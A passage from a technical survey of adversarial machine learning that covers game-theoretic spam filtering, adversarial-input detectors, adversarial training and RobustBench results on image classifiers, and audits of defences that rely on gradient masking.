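2. For each spam email that this filter would block, find the cheapest set of changes that would get it delivered. Assume that the spammer makes these changes if they cost less than the 20 points at stake.
3. Recalculate how often each possible email will occur as spam, by adding up the probabilities of all the original emails that the spammer would turn into it.
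4. Block or deliver each incoming email according to the new ratio.

Suppose a combination of words occurs in 100 spam emails and 5 legitimate ones. The ratio is 20, so the ordinary filter blocks it. The same combination with the word "syntax" added occurs in 4 spam emails and 2 legitimate ones, a ratio of 2, so the filter delivers it. The spammer loses 1 point by adding the word but gains 20 by getting the email delivered, so the spammer will add it to all 100 spam emails. A filter that anticipates this blocks the version with the word, which now occurs in 104 spam emails and 2 legitimate ones. It delivers the version without the word, which should now come only from legitimate senders. It therefore stops all the spam and blocks 2 legitimate emails instead of 5.

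Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam emails when they were not disguised and all 481 when the spammer could add words. The new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

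These results depend on strong assumptions. Both players know each other's gains and costs, and the spammer knows the ordinary filter's probabilities but not that the defender has replaced it. The defender also assumes that the spammer always picks the disguise with the lowest cost. In the example, a spammer who never adds "syntax" would get all 100 emails delivered, because the new filter treats the undisguised version as safe.

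The advantage of moving last is also temporary. When Dalvi and colleagues let the players take turns, they never settled into an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone. Words the spammer added became common in spam and stopped helping, so the spammer dropped them. The words then became signs of legitimate email again, and the spammer went back to using them.

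In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that attackers have perfect knowledge of the classifier. But relaxing this assumption may not help the defender much, because an attacker can use Lowd and Meek's efficient algorithms to learn enough about a linear classifier to evade it.

### Committing to a filter first

A mail provider usually has to release its spam filter before spammers respond, and they can test emails against it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before replying. The defender chooses the filter's weights w to minimise its loss after the sender's best reply. The sender weighs the benefit of a lower spam score against a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the original and altered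 emails.

In the simplest version, the sender's benefit is proportional to the drop in score. The sender's best reply is to move every email a distance of ‖w‖/ρ directly against the weights, where ρ sets the size of the penalty for changing an email. This lowers the score by ‖w‖²/ρ. With weights (3, 4) and ρ = 100, each email moves by 0.05 and its score falls by 0.25. An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget of 0.05 would lower the score by the same amount here, but the Stackelberg sender moves further as ‖w‖ grows, because a move of the same size then lowers the score more.

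The defender can allow for this reply during training. Under the hinge loss, an ordinary support vector machine is trained to score spam at least 1 and legitimate mail at most −1. The Stackelberg version changes these thresholds to 1.25 and −0.75, so that the scores meet the original thresholds after the shift. As the penalty for changing messages grows to infinity, the shift vanishes and the result is the ordinary support vector machine.

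A worst-case attacker is also a special case of the model. If the sender's gain always equals the defender's loss, the defender trains on the most damaging change to each email, much as in adversarial training. Brückner and Scheffer consider this too pessimistic for spam, since a spammer who wants profit isn't trying to maximise the provider's loss.

Filters were trained on old emails and tested on later ones from four collections. A filter built on the assumption that the sender's benefit levels off once an email's score is low did significantly better than the worst-case version in 48 comparisons and significantly worse in 9. It needed considerably more computing time than an ordinary filter, and its advantage shrank as the training set grew. On a collection that covered only about three months, most methods performed alike, probably because the mail had hardly changed. The later spam came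 from senders who had never seen these filters, so the tests measured how well the filters handled ordinary changes in spam over time, not how well they handled attackers responding to them.

### A game with two attacks

A defender who commits to one fixed response can be at a disadvantage. Suppose the defender can guard against only one of two attacks at a time. Attack A succeeds 80 per cent of the time when unguarded and attack B succeeds 50 per cent, but either succeeds 10 per cent of the time when guarded. If the defender always guards against A, the attacker uses B and succeeds half the time. If the defender always guards against B, the attacker uses A and succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

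The defender can do better by choosing at random. If the defender guards against A with probability q, the success rates are

A: 0.8 − 0.7q  B: 0.1 + 0.4q

When q is 7/11, or about 64 per cent, both attacks succeed equally often, about 35 per cent of the time. The attacker therefore gains nothing by switching between them, even knowing q. This holds only if the attacker does not know which attack the defender is guarding against at the moment.

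Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, reached a similar conclusion for classifiers. In their game, the attacker picks a pattern of behaviour with a known reward and is penalised if caught, while the defender is also penalised for false alarms. They found that the defender must randomise, and should choose among rules that flag any behaviour whose reward to an attacker exceeds some threshold. The greater an action's reward to an attacker, the more often the defender flags it. The attacker's best response is to imitate normal behaviour, but only the kinds with the highest reward.

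Knowing the attacker's costs can improve the defence further. Suppose that attack A uses up equipment the attacker values at half a success. The defender can now guard against A only 20 per cent of the time and against B the other 80. A then succeeds 66 per cent of the time but is worth only 0.16 of a success after the expense. B has no such expense and succeeds 18 per cent of the time, so a rational attacker chooses B. But if the defender is wrong and the equipment costs the attacker nothing, the attacker chooses A and succeeds 66 per cent of the time.

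The guarantee no longer holds if the model omits an attack. If attack C, which nobody guards against, succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the attacker will use it, and the 35 per cent limit on A and B won't matter. If the defender had known about C and could guard against it as well as the others, the best mixture would guard against A about 52 per cent of the time, B 16 per cent and C 33 per cent. The attacker would then succeed about 44 per cent of the time. Most of the gap between 35 and 60 per cent therefore comes from not knowing about C, and the rest from having one more attack to cover.

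### Beliefs in place of common knowledge

Game theory usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that the players know each other's aims and options and know that the others know them. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) considers this unrealistic in security, where opponents hide such information. Adversarial risk analysis models the problem only from the defender's point of view. The defender describes the attacker with probabilities, uses these to predict a range of attacks, and chooses the response with the best expected result.

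Banks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Chance could affect the outcome even if the defender knew both sides' choices. The defender is also unsure of the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs. Finally, the defender is unsure how the attacker makes decisions, which may be by calculating an equilibrium or by following a habit.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, applied this approach to Dalvi and colleagues' filter. They simulate many possible spammers, each with gains, costs and beliefs about the filter drawn at random from the defender's estimates, and work out each one's best attack. The share of simulated spammers who would turn email x into email x′ becomes a weight:

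P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) · P(spammer turns x into x′)

In Dalvi and colleagues' version, every weight is 0 or 1. Suppose instead that 70 per cent of the simulated spammers in the earlier example add "syntax". The version with the word then accounts for 74 spam emails and 2 legitimate ones, a ratio of 37. The version without it accounts for 30 and 5, a ratio of 6. Both ratios exceed 5.5, so the filter blocks both versions. The careless spammer no longer gets through, but the filter now blocks 7 legitimate emails instead of 2.

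Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a simulated spammer who could add one word to each email. The filter's accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. They then made the spammer's estimates of how the filter would respond differ from what the defender expected, and accuracy stayed above 87 per cent. As the mismatch grew, the filter's lead over one that assumed common knowledge tended to grow too. When the spammer did behave as expected, allowing for too much uncertainty reduced accuracy.

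To predict what a spammer will do, the defender must also predict what the spammer believes about the filter, which may depend on what the spammer thinks the defender expects. This reasoning could continue indefinitely, so the analyst stops where information runs out. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess. The calculation can also become enormous. If a spammer can add or remove any of 54 words, each incoming email has about 18 million billion possible originals.

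### The case for modelling the attacker

A norm ball treats all changes of the same size alike, although some would break a malicious program and others would not help the attacker. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) measured how much it can help to account for these differences. Its classifier used 76 yes-or-no features to sort programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software. It was right 68 per cent of the time on clean data and 52 per cent after a simulated attacker changed at most one feature of each malicious program.

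They then tried two defences that average the classifier's predictions over the possible original programs. One gave equal weight to every program that differed from the received one in a single feature, so it accounted for how much the attacker could change but not for the attacker's aims. Accuracy stayed at 52 per cent. The other gave more weight to programs that an attacker would have had reason to change into the received one, and accuracy rose to 66 per cent.

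The comparison favours the attacker model because Gallego and colleagues centred the defender's beliefs on the simulated attacker's true values. The equal-weight method is also much weaker than a classifier trained for stability. The experiment shows that good information about an attacker can be valuable, but a real defender may not have information this good.

Preparing for an attacker who knows more than real ones do can also weaken a defence. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) studies software agents that learn to respond to intruders in simulated computer networks, and reports that agents trained against a worst-case intruder learned worse policies than they could have.

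For image networks, working backwards from an altered picture to its possible originals takes too much computation, so Gallego and colleagues simulate attackers during training, varying the size and number of the attackers' steps at random. On MNIST, this made a small network more robust to two gradient-based attacks than ordinary adversarial training did. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) models the attacker as a random process that alters inputs, and derives both adversarial training and randomised smoothing as limiting cases of this model.

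### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector can refuse to classify an input that looks unlike the training data. The defender does not need to predict the attacker's aims, but must assume that adversarial inputs differ recognisably from normal ones. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) describes the structure that many detectors share. The detector compares the outputs of one or more of the network's layers for an input with their outputs for known examples of each class. It gives each class a score, which falls as the input moves away from that class's examples. If every score is below a threshold, the system rejects the input.

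Detectors differ in how they make the comparison. Some look at the nearest training examples, while others estimate how dense the training data are around the input. Another type uses a network trained to reconstruct normal inputs and flags any input with a large reconstruction error. A few train a separate classifier on simulated attacks, so they depend more on the attacks their designers anticipated.

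Crecchi and colleagues point out that comparing each input with many stored examples is slow. Their design instead learns a small set of reference points. It needed up to 73 times fewer points on MNIST and up to 50 times fewer on CIFAR-10, without losing accuracy.

The designer usually sets the threshold on clean data by choosing how many legitimate inputs to reject. Crecchi and colleagues use a rate of 10 per cent in one illustration. At that rate, if one input in a thousand is an attack and the detector catches 95 per cent of attacks, a million inputs produce 950 correct rejections and 99,900 false ones, so more than 99 per cent of the rejected inputs are legitimate. A looser threshold would reject fewer legitimate inputs but could miss more attacks that resemble ordinary data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that the supposed traces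 of an attack are not inherent to adversarial inputs.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong and needn't find the correct label. He counts a detector as robust on an input if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within distance ε. Rejecting the clean version counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

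Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an input and is at least as accurate against changes of up to ε/2. The classifier gives the detector's answer for any input the detector accepts. For a rejected input, it searches within ε/2 for any point that the detector accepts and gives the detector's answer for that point.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved a clean input x by at most ε/2. The search always finds a point that the detector accepts, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered input, and therefore within ε of x. The detector is robust on x out to that distance, so it correctly labels any point it accepts there.

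The same reasoning appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The search may take too long for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. But the search needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier labels any point within ε/2 of it differently. This detector may also be slow, and its accuracy on clean inputs is guaranteed only to be at least the classifier's robust accuracy. If the classifier is right on 90 per cent of clean images and 60 per cent of attacked ones, the detector might correctly accept only 60 per cent of clean images.

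A limit on robust classifiers at one perturbation budget therefore also applies to detectors at twice that budget. In Tsipras and colleagues' example with 10,000 weak features, a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy at a budget of 0.06, and the same limit holds for detectors at a budget of 0.12.

The theorem can also be used to check published results. Tramèr calculated the robust accuracy that the claims for 14 detectors implied for a classifier at half the distance. In 12 cases, it was well above that of the best classifiers of the time. One CIFAR-10 detector's reported results implied 75 per cent robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30 per cent. The detector's designers had probably overestimated it, since the alternative is that they had made a major advance in classification without noticing. Most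 of the 14 detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks.

Another detector's reported results implied at least 74 per cent accuracy on MNIST, even when attackers could change an image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. With changes that large, an attacker could often replace one genuine digit with another, which no detector could recognise as an attack.

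Certified results fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39 per cent on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and a separately developed detector reached 37 per cent at 8/255. Being able to reject inputs thus seems to let a defence cover roughly twice the distance.

The proof needs a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for stickers and other patches, the number of adjacent pixels they cover, lacks this property, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also doesn't rule out a detector that works well against a particular group of attackers. A bank that recognises the habits of known fraudsters may stop most of them while those habits last, even if there is no distance within which its detector withstands every change.

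## Benchmark experiments on image classifiers

How well adversarial training works depends on how close its simulated attack comes to the worst change the budget allows. Researchers have tested this mainly on photographs, by training networks against one attack and attacking them with others.

### Adversarial training step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a maximum inside a minimum:

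min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L is the loss, and E is the average over inputs x with labels y. The attacker looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and the defender looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss were close to zero for every permitted change, no attack within the budget could succeed.

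The attack they used, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the one-step attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has left its permitted range, return it to the nearest end of that range.
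5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let the attack change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and took seven steps of 2. A pixel value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 105 and a higher value always raises the loss, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which the attack cuts back to 108.

The defender then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, as in ordinary training. The network has changed by the time the same image comes up again, so the defender runs the attack again from scratch. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, guarantees that this update is in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but the loss on attacked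 images still fell steadily during training.

To find out how much the attack might be missing, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many widely separated points, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. There might still be rare points with much higher loss that cannot be found by following gradients.

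Their CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2 per cent of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3 per cent after adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network scored 45.8 per cent. A later suite of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, reduced the published model's accuracy to 44.04 per cent. Training against a single strong attack had therefore protected the network almost as well against other attacks within the same perturbation limit.

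Training against a weak attack can leave a network with no protection. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained against the one-step attack at 8/255 had 84.89 per cent clean accuracy but 0 per cent robust accuracy. The likely cause is the convoluted loss surface that Qin and colleagues found after this kind of training. Improved one-step methods reached about 36 to 42 per cent robust accuracy.

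The network also needs to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to give every image the same label, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate.

The main drawback is the extra computation, since every attack step runs the network forwards and backwards. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) state in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each training update by nine. After training, the network needs only one run per image, whereas randomised smoothing needs thousands.

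### The TRADES loss

Mądry and colleagues' loss uses only attacked images, so a designer cannot choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, makes this choice explicit by minimising

L(f(x), y) + β · max_δ KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one list of probabilities differs from another, and it is zero when they are the same. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any permitted change that moves the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. It does not use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

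Suppose there are two classes, and network A gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack, while network B gives it 0.8 and 0.7. With β = 0.5, A's loss is 0.22 and B's is 0.24, so training favours A. With β = 5, A's loss is 1.24 and B's is 0.35, so training favours B. At β = 0 the method becomes ordinary training, and a very large β favours a network that gives the same output for every image.

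In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64 to 84.92 per cent and raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 49.14 to 56.61 per cent.

### Robust overfitting

Part of TRADES's apparent advantage over Mądry and colleagues' method came from how long the networks had trained. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter showed that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. The network is memorising how to resist attacks on particular training images. Running ordinary training for too long usually harms clean accuracy much less.

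Rice and colleagues limited memorisation by stopping training when robust accuracy peaked on a separate set of images. This was enough for PGD training to match TRADES. Their model has 85.34 per cent clean and 53.42 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 84.92 and 53.08 for TRADES, although their network was twice as wide. Training on more images also reduces memorisation, and most of the later improvements on CIFAR-10 came from models trained this way.

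### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking that tests every model with the same attacks. The attacker knows everything about the model. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. The two CIFAR sets also have an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

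The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to change:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss that depends on the ratio between differences in class scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer;
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's outputs.

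The ratio in the second attack stays the same if a network multiplies all its scores by ten, so this form of gradient masking does not weaken the attack.

Croce and colleagues exclude from their benchmark three kinds of defence that often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust. One kind has zero gradients, for example because it rounds its inputs. Another makes random choices while it runs, and the third solves an optimisation problem for every input. These rules make the scores more reliable, but they also exclude some defences that work, such as randomised smoothing, which makes random choices but has a proof of robustness.

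The rules do not catch every case of gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a fully differentiable network, with none of the usual obstructive components, that resisted gradient attacks through masking alone. AutoAttack warns if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because an attack without gradients should not do better than attacks with them. This happened with a defence whose designers had reported 52.4 per cent robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.50 per cent, and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced that to 7.40 per cent.

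The ranking also accounts for attacks designed for particular defences. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, modifies a trained network by suppressing small variations in its internal signals. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to raise one network's robust accuracy from 71.07 to 72.08 per cent. According to RobustBench, the score fell to 68.94 per cent when evaluators used a smooth approximation of the suppressing step to compute gradients, and the modified network now ranks below the original.

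AutoAttack's figures seem dependable for ordinary adversarially trained networks. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a separately derived 30-step attack gave almost the same results on the top models. On Mądry and colleagues' network, the two best attacks on record differed by only 0.03 points.

### The record from 2018 to 2026

The table below gives percentages for leading or historically important entries. Robust accuracy is the lowest figure that any evaluator has reported to RobustBench. The last column shows the best clean accuracy of any ordinary model by that year, as listed in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026). The first row instead shows the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own network with ordinary training.

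| Data | Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2018 | PGD training | 87.14 | 44.04 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | TRADES | 84.92 | 53.08 | 99.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | Extra photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 | 99.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2020 | Extra photographs, larger network | 91.10 | 65.87 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.27 | 71.07 | 99.50 |
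| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, larger network | 93.68 | 73.71 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2025 to July 2026 | No new entry | 93.68 | 73.71 | 99.50 |
| ImageNet | 2019 | PGD training, ResNet-50 | 62.56 | 29.22 | 87.54 |
| ImageNet | 2020 | Wider ResNet | 68.46 | 38.14 | 90.20 |
| ImageNet | 2022 | XCiT, a transformer | 73.76 | 47.60 | 91.00 |
| ImageNet | February 2023 | Swin-L, a larger transformer | 78.92 | 59.56 | 91.00 |
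| ImageNet | December 2023 | Swin-L with a different training method | 78.62 | 59.68 | 91.00 |
| ImageNet | 2025 to July 2026 | No new entry | 78.62 | 59.68 | 91.00 |

Ordinary models have almost no robust accuracy. RobustBench's ordinary reference networks have clean accuracies of 94.78 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 76.52 per cent on ImageNet, but both fall to 0 per cent under attack.

Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model in the ranking dated from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on CIFAR-10. Researchers may have made progress that they did not submit, but the public record shows none for about two years. Bunzel puts MeanSparse first on ImageNet with an AutoAttack score of 62.12 per cent, but the adaptive test used on CIFAR-10 exposed the same weakness on ImageNet, and Croce and colleagues now list the model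 at 58.92 per cent.

How much clean accuracy robust models lose depends heavily on the comparison. The best robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.3 per cent of clean images, compared with 0.5 per cent for the best ordinary model, but the best ordinary models often have different designs and more training data. For a fairer comparison, Bunzel matched robust models with ordinary ones of the same design. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

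These averages include many old models. One robust network from 2023 with a common design, WideResNet-28-10, has 92.44 per cent clean accuracy and 67.31 per cent robust accuracy. RobustBench's ordinary version of the same design has 94.78 per cent clean accuracy, and Bunzel uses a published figure of 96.0. The robust network's clean accuracy is therefore two to four points lower, although it also trained on 20 million synthetic images.

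The loss of clean accuracy is greater when there are more classes. The best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench has 75.22 per cent clean accuracy and 42.66 per cent robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 96.08 per cent clean accuracy.

### What raised the scores

Several teams trained the same large network, WideResNet-70-16, on different sets of images, so comparing their results gives a rough measure of how much extra data helps. The figures are percentages from RobustBench.

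| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 set | 2020 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Standard set and extra photographs | 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Standard set and 1 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| Standard set and 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| Standard set and 50 million better synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

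A million synthetic images added about seven points of robust accuracy. Using 100 million added only two more, but 50 million from a better generator added nearly five on top of that. Other details of training also changed between these entries, so the gains are not due to the images alone. Clean accuracy rose as well, which supports the view of Schmidt et al. and Raghunathan et al. that a shortage of data accounts for some of the clean accuracy lost when classifiers are made robust.

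Larger networks help most when there are enough images to train them. With a million synthetic images, moving from an 18-layer network to WideResNet-28-10 raised robust accuracy from 56.66 to 60.73 per cent. WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.20, and an even deeper network only 64.58. When trained on the standard set alone, WideResNet-70-16 scored 0.3 points more than a network with half as many layers.

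On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 robust models that Bunzel examined used no extra training data, so the improvement came from other changes. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes in design and training considerably improved robustness. One change replaced the layer that cuts the picture into patches with a few convolutions. In one of their families of networks, robust accuracy rose from 49.46 per cent for the smallest network to 57.70 per cent for the largest. Training also became longer. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports that the leading Swin-L network went through the data 300 times, with heavy random alteration of the images.

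Another way to recover clean accuracy is to combine a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, does this and reaches 95.19 per cent clean and 69.71 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is almost eight points higher than the top entry's, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. However, both networks have to run on every image.

### Scaling laws and the human limit

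Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computation could take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted a formula to the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the experiments determine. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

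When the images are good, the number of parameters and the number of images should grow at about the same rate, according to the formula. With 100 times as much computation, a designer should use a network about 9 times as large and 11 times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69 to 71.59 per cent. Their record of 73.71 per cent required more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

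The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times as many as the record model used. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments and assumes the same training method and type of network, so a more efficient method could change it.

To see why a limit might exist, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, tried to classify the altered pictures. The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39 per cent of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so some of the attacks had in effect turned the picture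 into one of a different animal.

Assuming people would correctly classify every image the network got right, average human accuracy would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted limit. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49 per cent and the human figure to 96.46 per cent, which still leaves much of the gap between them.

The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The attack also targeted the network, so the results do not show how well people would classify pictures designed to fool humans. But one clear case is enough to show that a change of 8/255 can alter what a picture appears to depict. Yang and colleagues' distance measurements do not rule this out, because they compared only existing photographs. Some of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 may therefore occur because the perturbation budget is too large for the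 data.

### Penalties compared with adversarial training

Several regularisation methods also have models submitted by their designers, so they can be compared with adversarial training under the same attacks. The first seven rows of the table are for CIFAR-10 and the rest are for ImageNet, and all figures are percentages. The gradient penalty comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024). The Jacobian method, from 2020, trains a network so that its input gradients look like natural images.

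| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian method | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79 | 0.26 |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Local linearity, Qin and colleagues | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28 | 52.84 |
| Curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 83.11 | 38.50 |
| Improved one-step training | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34 | 43.21 |
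| PGD training, small network, synthetic images | PreActResNet-18 | 83.53 | 56.66 |
| Gradient penalty | Swin-B | 77.76 | 51.56 |
| Adversarial training | Swin-B | 76.16 | 56.16 |
| Gradient penalty | Swin-L | 79.36 | 53.82 |
| Adversarial training | Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 |

The Jacobian method failed almost completely, although it shaped the gradients at every training image. Natural-looking gradients can still be large, and they may change a short distance from the image. The curvature penalty did protect the network, but by about five points less than one-step adversarial training on a similar network with nearly the same clean accuracy. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported a smaller gap using weaker attacks.

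Qin and colleagues' local-linearity penalty, which searches the whole region around each image, did about as well as TRADES. Penalties that searched this region more thoroughly did better on CIFAR-10.

The ImageNet results weaken this pattern. The gradient penalty, a form of double backpropagation, uses only the slope at unaltered images. Yet it kept about nine-tenths of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly higher clean accuracy and about 60 per cent of the computation. Its designers found that it depends on smooth activation functions, which modern transformers use. Older networks use ReLU, whose slope changes abruptly, so the slope at an image can be a less reliable guide to what an attacker will find nearby than it is in a smoother network.

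Adversarial training still holds every top position, but its lead over a penalty that doesn't simulate attacks is now about five points on these networks, much smaller than the early CIFAR-10 results suggested.

### Attacks outside the budget

All these scores apply to changes within one norm and one budget. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, for example, resisted changes of up to 0.3, the budget used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply when changes were slightly larger. The tests do not cover attackers who rotate a picture or put a sticker on it. Croce and colleagues say that a good score does not guarantee safety in a deployed system.

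The benchmark also ranks only classifiers that must always answer, so it is of little use for judging systems that reject suspicious inputs. Croce and colleagues did test how well low confidence scores from robust networks identify unfamiliar images. Networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness were generally worse at this than ordinary ones, so adding a confidence threshold to a robust network may produce a weaker filter than adding one to an ordinary network.

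Adversarial training can make a network more sensitive to changes that no attacker designed. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 74.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly through heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent correctly. Across the full collection of blur, noise and weather effects, however, adversarial training improved accuracy on average.

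## Audits of published defences by adaptive attack

A public ranking applies the same attacks to every model, but a defence with an unusual design may need an attack made for it. In an audit, researchers study how someone else's published defence works, build an attack against it and compare the result with the figure the defence's designers reported. The auditors keep to the designers' threat model, which is usually white-box. Biggio and Roli point out that white-box testing shows how badly a system could do in the worst case.

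Five audits published between 2016 and 2022 covered 42 defences, all but one of them for image classifiers. Only two of the defences were as robust as their designers had reported. Many of the others relied on gradient masking.

### A score with steps

The mail filter from the first section labels an email spam if its score is above zero. Suppose its owner rounds every score up to a whole number. An email at (6, 3.3) used to score 0.7 and now scores 1. Positive scores stay positive and the rest stay at or below zero, so every email keeps its label and the decision boundary does not move.

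But the slope is now zero. A slight change to the email leaves its score at 1, so an attack that follows the slope has no direction to go in. The email is still only 0.5 from the boundary in a straight line, although the owner might conclude that the filter is robust. If a spammer moves the email to (5.6, 3.7), the unrounded score falls to −0.1, which rounds to 0, and the filter lets it through.

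The spammer can find this move by calculating the slope from the unrounded score, or by comparing points far enough apart that the rounded score changes. A spammer who cannot see the scores can try emails that fool a similar filter that doesn't round its scores.

### Defensive distillation

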